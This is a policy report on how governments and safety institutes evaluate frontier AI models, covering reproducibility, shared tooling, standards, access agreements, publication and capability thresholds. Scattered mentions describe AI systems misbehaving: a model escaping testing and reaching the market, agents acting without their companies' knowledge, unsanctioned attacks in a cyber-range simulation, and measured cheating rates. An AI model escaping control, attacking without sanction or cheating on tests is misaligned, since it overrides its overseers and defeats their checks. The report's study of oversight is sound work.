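Taking part in a joint exercise does not show that an institute could reproduce the result. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the documented roles of the Network's ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, first graded responses and later designed fraud tasks and tools, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model.

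The paper is mainly concerned with authority. An institute that contributes tasks to someone else's test does not decide what counts as harm, how to score the answers or whether to repeat the test on the next model. The paper also examines twelve African evaluation projects. Those whose African leaders designed the test but did not control the computing, funding or access to models never achieved more than partial independence.

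The division of labour also limits what the exercises can show about measurement. If Singapore runs a model and Kenya grades the answers, the two can find out whether their graders agree, but not whether Kenya's computers, model host and software settings would have produced the same answers. Dividing the work is efficient for covering more languages, and Singapore alone could not have supplied native speakers of all of them, but an interlaboratory comparison requires institutions to duplicate each other's work.

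### What shared software settles

The pilot's teams ran their tests with UK AISI's Inspect and with Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that Singapore's institute uses. Both programs send questions to models, handle errors, record the results and come with many public benchmarks. Inspect also converts AI companies' different formats for messages and tool calls into common ones. A laboratory can therefore run another laboratory's test without rewriting it, and read the transcripts with the same tool.

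People using shared software still make most of the decisions, including the prompt, token limit, number of attempts, tools and autograder. They also choose where the model runs, which can affect its score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a model's answers can vary because of how the host groups requests, even at a temperature of zero, when the model should always output its most likely next word.

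The Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the host, every relevant setting and the exact version of the test code. It recommends numbering versions of a test so that readers can tell a bug fix from a change in design. It also asks evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and any autograder. If a second laboratory gets a different result, it can then look for the cause without reconstructing the test from a published description.

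Shared software can also spread mistakes. If Inspect extracted answers incorrectly on some benchmark, every institute using it would report the same wrong score. The pilot's teams found their parsing problem because their results disagreed. Laboratories could use shared software for routine tests and occasionally repeat an important one with independently written code to catch such errors.

### What the Network has agreed

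The Network took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. On 13 February 2026 the members published the areas they agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight.

Several of the members' recommendations would help laboratories reproduce each other's results. Evaluators should state their objective before they begin, explain their methods and choices, report each evaluation separately and include estimates of uncertainty. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short. They should also match the elicitation to the purpose of the test. The members want evaluations to be "in principle, repeatable", a wording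 that leaves room for secret tests. By "repeatable" they mean that others should be able to replicate the results, which metrologists would call reproducibility.

The remaining points are that headline findings should make sense to non-specialists and that evaluations should account for different languages and cultures. All eight points are general enough that two institutes could follow them and still get different scores, as the pilot's teams did on reading comprehension.

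The members left five questions open. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a model of how harm would occur, what evaluators should do first when resources are limited, or how much evaluators should disclose. They also disagreed about how flexible a report template should be. A rigid template would make reports easier to compare, but it could leave no room for the details that matter in an unusual test. Finally, the members had not agreed on a method for testing a whole AI system, such as a customer-service agent with its tools and filters, instead of the model inside it.

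NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will use the Network to advocate for American interests as well as good measurement. A shared procedure can serve both aims, but the Network's members may disagree about which risks should have a common test.

In July 2026 the Network published its first guidance on best practice. Its scope is narrower than the title, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, may suggest. It mainly helps outside evaluators run existing capability tests that a program or an autograder can mark. Besides agent tests and uplift studies, it excludes:

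- tests of safeguards, such as attempts to jailbreak a model
- assessments that need experts in the subject
- tests of propensity
- the design of new evaluations
- the interpretation of results

This leaves out most of the government work on serious misuse, including cyber ranges and laboratory trials with novices. The guidance also excludes interpretation, so two governments could follow it, agree that a model scored 62%, and disagree about whether that is dangerous. The guidance is still a sensible place to start, because institutes that cannot reproduce each other's scores on fixed questions are unlikely to do so with agents on a simulated network.

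UK AISI reports that individual members have since written about some of the open questions. Singapore's institute discusses how to test whole systems. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with the decision that the test will inform and ask which results would change it. They can then run a light test and go further only if they see a reason to. Repeating another laboratory's test is easier to justify under this advice when a difference of a few points would change the decision. The Network plans to turn to agents next.

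### The route to formal standards

Guidance from the Network is not binding. In the United States, one route to something more formal is the NIST AI Consortium, which NIST announced in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It brought together more than 280 organisations, including state and local governments, non-profits and companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. MeriTalk reports that NIST renamed it on 29 May 2026 and widened its purpose to include promoting American AI. Its six task groups include one on measurement methods and another on chemical and biological security.

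Another task group works on a "zero draft" for testing and evaluating AI. NIST prepares this preliminary text with outside comments and then offers it to a standards organisation, whose members can revise it, vote on it or drop it. Starting from a complete text may save time, since committees can otherwise spend months deciding what a standard should cover. It also gives the draft's writers considerable influence over the standard, and some members of the consortium sell the models it would help to test.

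Standards of this kind are normally voluntary, but regulators and customers can give them weight by referring to them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to be reproducible. A standard could specify what evidence is enough to meet that requirement.

### Whether standards would come too early

A formal standard can take years to revise, but many AI tests stop being useful within months. If a standard named particular benchmarks, evaluators might have to keep using them after every leading model had passed. Developers would also know which tests to train for. Scores would then rise, and different laboratories might get very similar results, but the scores would become a poorer measure of what the models could do on other tasks.

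Standard settings can become outdated quickly. In July 2025 the Network's members found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost nothing to scores. A committee could reasonably have made 2.5 million the standard. But models released around that November made good use of much larger budgets. Every laboratory that followed the standard would have understated these models' capabilities by similar amounts, and their agreement would have made the low scores look more reliable.

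The usual reply is that a standard can fix the procedure while the test items change. Exam boards, for example, write new questions each year but keep the same rules for setting, marking and checking them. An AI standard could require evaluators to use unpublished items, validate any autograder against human graders, and report the token limit, without specifying the questions. After the July exercise, UK AISI advised setting the token limit past the point where extra tokens stop helping. That advice still applied after the figure of 2.5 million tokens became outdated. But UK AISI suggests finding that point with a comparable model, and an older model may stop benefiting from extra tokens long before a new one does.

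Changing a test's items makes scores harder to compare over time. Testers can adjust for this by running a stored open-weight model on both the old and new items. Suppose it scores 50% on the old items and 40% on the new ones, and a new model scores 60% on the new ones. Under the one-parameter formula from item response theory, the new model would have scored about 69% on the old items. This works only if the two sets test the same ability and differ only in difficulty. Testers would also need to keep the old items private and replace the stored model when it became too weak to be informative.

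A fixed procedure does not fully prevent developers from training a model for the test. They can prepare it for a familiar format without seeing the questions, which the Network warns can also raise scores. Changing the questions would not solve this, so a standard would need to let evaluators change the format as well.

Delaying a standard also has drawbacks. The pilot's experts met every week and had to share code and read transcripts together to explain a gap in results on school mathematics. Governments cannot repeat that effort for every pair of results they want to compare. A standard could already require evaluators to report how they extracted answers, which limits they set, where the model ran and how many attempts it had. These requirements would remain useful even if all the current benchmarks disappeared. There is less agreement on the right settings for agent evaluations and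 uplift studies, so a standard for those should require evaluators to disclose their settings rather than prescribe them.

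## How governments obtain, publish and use test results

A test result has no practical effect unless someone acts on it, even when two institutes get the same score. Before anyone can act, a developer has to provide the model and the testers have to be free to share what they found. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union handle each stage differently.

| Stage | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
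|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary agreements, plus a voluntary framework for cyber tests | Voluntary | The Commission can demand documents and access |
| Publication | Few assessments of named models since June 2026 | Regular reports, with dangerous details withheld | Officials announce their requests and were still studying the answers in November |
| Decision | No licensing, but the government has used export controls | UK AISI advises and cannot block a release | The Commission can restrict a model and fine its developer |

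### Access to the model

CAISI, the US centre, obtains models by agreement with their developers. It announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

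In June 2026 President Trump added another route, for cyber capabilities only, through Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He told security and economic agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

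A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but the administration had not published it in September. That month it reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents. Outsiders therefore cannot check which abilities the tests cover or how high the threshold is.

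UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, and it has had close access. OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before release with the cyber classifiers switched off. Developers benefit because the institute finds weaknesses they can fix before attackers discover them.

The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

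How early these powers apply is in dispute. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out. A Commission official said in October that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal disputes. By the official's account, American and British testers can get a model by consent before the Commission can legally require access.

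The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, received extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. After the summer's incidents, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On 6 November it asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

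Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In such cases, the power to demand information from companies is of limited use.

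### What the EU expects of an evaluation

Under the EU AI Act, developers do most of the testing, and the European Commission checks whether they did it properly. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes one way to meet the Act's requirements. A developer that does not sign must show that it meets them another way. The code asks for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

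Internal validity is the degree to which a result is free of methodological faults in the test. A developer can support it with a large enough sample, statistical tests, checks that the model was not trained on the test data, and a close reading of transcripts. Suppose the company in the accountancy example reports that its model never reached the file server in 30 attempts. If the command line crashed in 12 of them, the result lacks internal validity, even if the simulated office was realistic.

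Developers can support external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions and by testing in varied environments.

In the code of practice, reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A developer can have an independent group repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office enough code, data and documentation to repeat it. Rerunning a test is a weaker check than having another laboratory build it from scratch, because a rerun repeats any faults in the original files.

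The code does not specify how narrow a margin of error must be or how closely a simulation must resemble a real network, so the AI Office has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. A developer could meet all the requirements by making a modest claim about a narrow test, without showing whether the model is dangerous.

Virkkunen describes testing of very capable models by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. The Act itself requires evaluation, including adversarial testing, but the requirement for independent outside evaluators comes from the code, which allows exceptions. One exception covers models that are similar to, or safer than, a model already shown to be safe enough.

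### The American publication halt

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. About a week after Trump signed the June order, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations, and that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

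The centre's next major assessment was of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The centre and UK AISI jointly published their findings in July, so the halt in publishing was not absolute. In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped releasing its reports. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The story, which La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, does not mention the Kimi assessment.

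The centre still contributes to public work, including work on methods, but its own assessments of American models appear to have stayed private since June. On 16 October it issued guidance on handling AI incidents. Later that month Scale AI released DualChem, its joint chemistry benchmark with the centre. Scale, rather than the government, published the results for about 30 models. FedScoop reports that the models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use.

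The Chinese exception has a reasonable explanation. Evaluating foreign models is one of the centre's tasks, and anyone can download an open-weight model without promising its developer confidentiality, whereas American developers share unreleased models under agreements that protect their secrets. The pattern can still mislead readers. Suppose the centre tests five American and five Chinese models and finds the same serious flaw in three of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, each report can be accurate, but readers may wrongly conclude that the flaw is specific to Chinese models.

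UK AISI has continued to publish findings, including some that embarrassed it or the developers it depends on. It reported its own July security incident, the cheating rates of named models and, on 1 December, that two OpenAI models had succeeded on its hardest cyber range. Outsiders can use these reports to check its statistics and criticise its set-up, but they cannot tell from them what it left out.

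### Money and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is roughly $80–90 million.

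The difference limits which measurements each institute can afford. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost the equivalent of nearly a fifth of the American centre's regular annual budget. A trial large enough to detect a doubling reliably would cost roughly $18 million by one estimate, which is more than the American centre's entire funding for the year but about a fifth of UK AISI's.

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. It also had help from a panel of independent scientists, and the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The unit's size matters less if developers and outside evaluators do most of the tests, but its staff still need enough expertise to recognize a bad test.

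American legislators have proposed more money for CAISI. One draft bill would have authorised $100 million. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. Neither had passed as of July.

### From a score to a threshold

The best-known capability thresholds are in developers' own safety policies and are written in words rather than scores. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

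In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. It gave only a small group access to the full cyber capabilities. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench does not show that it reached that level, because the benchmark covers only known flaws in one program. Irregular's tests were closer to the definition of Critical, but Astra did not successfully attack any of their "fully hardened" targets.

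To get from these results to "Critical", OpenAI had to decide how many systems count as "many", what counts as "hardened", and how much doubt to accept. The last choice depends on the cost of each possible mistake. If p is the probability that the model is above the threshold, L is the loss from treating a dangerous model as safe, and D is the cost of restricting a safe one, then restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

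p > D / (D + L)

Suppose p is the probability that a model is dangerous. If restricting a safe model is as bad as treating a dangerous one as safe, a company should restrict the model when p is above 50%. If treating a dangerous model as safe is 19 times as bad, it should do so when p is above 5%. Testers can help estimate p, but they cannot measure how much harm to accept in return for earlier access, so two officials could agree on every score and still make different decisions.

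Astra later succeeded on Zero Energy, which supports OpenAI's caution. UK AISI announced the result three months after OpenAI made its decision. But the range had a configuration error and was missing protections, so people can still disagree about whether the target was hardened.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons raise the same problem. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. CB-2 covers models that could help more capable groups make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

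If Anthropic is wrong about CB-1, it has added safeguards the model did not need. Wrongly concluding that a model falls short of CB-2 could leave a more dangerous model without enough protection, so that conclusion needs stronger evidence. Such evidence is hard to get because a direct test would be too dangerous and no large laboratory trial has covered experts. Knowledge questions, planning tasks and expert opinion can inform the decision, but it is largely a judgement.

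Outside testers of Astra supplied independent measurements and found behaviour that a capability threshold would not cover, such as the unsanctioned attacks in UK AISI's simulation. Transformer reports that the developers of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable publicly credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but did not credit CAISI with any. CAISI may have reported findings privately. The companies themselves wrote the thresholds and decided which models had crossed them.

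### When governments make the decision

In the first half of 2026 the US government, without a licensing system, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

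The restrictions may still have been justified, since officials may have had intelligence about attackers that the centre's tests did not cover. But when the government does not explain how a measurement affected its decision, the next developer cannot tell which result would lead to restrictions, and testers do not know which uncertainty they most need to reduce.

UK AISI has no power to block a model, but it has better access to government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The EU has a more formal process, but by mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction over the summer's incidents. Virkkunen said in November that information requests come first and investigations could follow.

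### Consent, politics and time

A developer that expects a bad result can refuse a voluntary test, share the model late or limit what testers may do with it. Governments may therefore not be testing the most dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in the American framework if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the earlier agreements did not cover every leading company or provide for public reporting of results.

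The case for voluntary cooperation is that testers need not only the model but also versions without safeguards, engineers who can explain faults, and advance notice of new models. A company that is legally compelled to help can comply while giving as little as it can. The British institute has produced most of the detailed public evidence on cyber misuse without any power to compel access, and the Commission has had its powers for only a few months. Cooperation may become harder if governments use the results to block releases, since a developer that volunteers a model could fare worse than one that does not. A legal duty on every developer would remove that disadvantage without preventing closer cooperation.

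Political influence is a more serious problem for the American centre than for its counterparts. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money, as closeness to the prime minister may have done for UK AISI. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders would have trouble detecting a change when the results are secret.

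Secrecy is useful in cyber testing because a detailed report could help criminals choose a model, reveal an unfixed flaw, or show a developer how to train a model to score just below the threshold. These risks are reasons to withhold test items and some findings, but they are weaker reasons to withhold who sets the threshold, what kinds of ability it covers or how many models have crossed it.

Officials can also have secret work checked without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres depend on the Defense Department for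 money, not on AI developers, so they would guard better against technical errors than against political pressure.

Time limits what even a well-funded and independent tester can learn. The American framework allows up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, and a developer can offer less. In that time, testers can run many automated cyber tests at once, but they cannot fit in an eight-week laboratory trial with novices. UK AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. A government can prepare ranges and questions before a model arrives, but it still has to find the prompts and tools that suit the model, read the transcripts and repeat any runs that went wrong.

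A longer wait also delays defenders' access to a useful model, while attackers may already have a similar one from another developer. Releasing a closed model in stages reduces this problem, because trusted partners can start fixing their systems while testing continues and the developer can still tighten access. Developers of open-weight models can't tighten access once they publish the weights.
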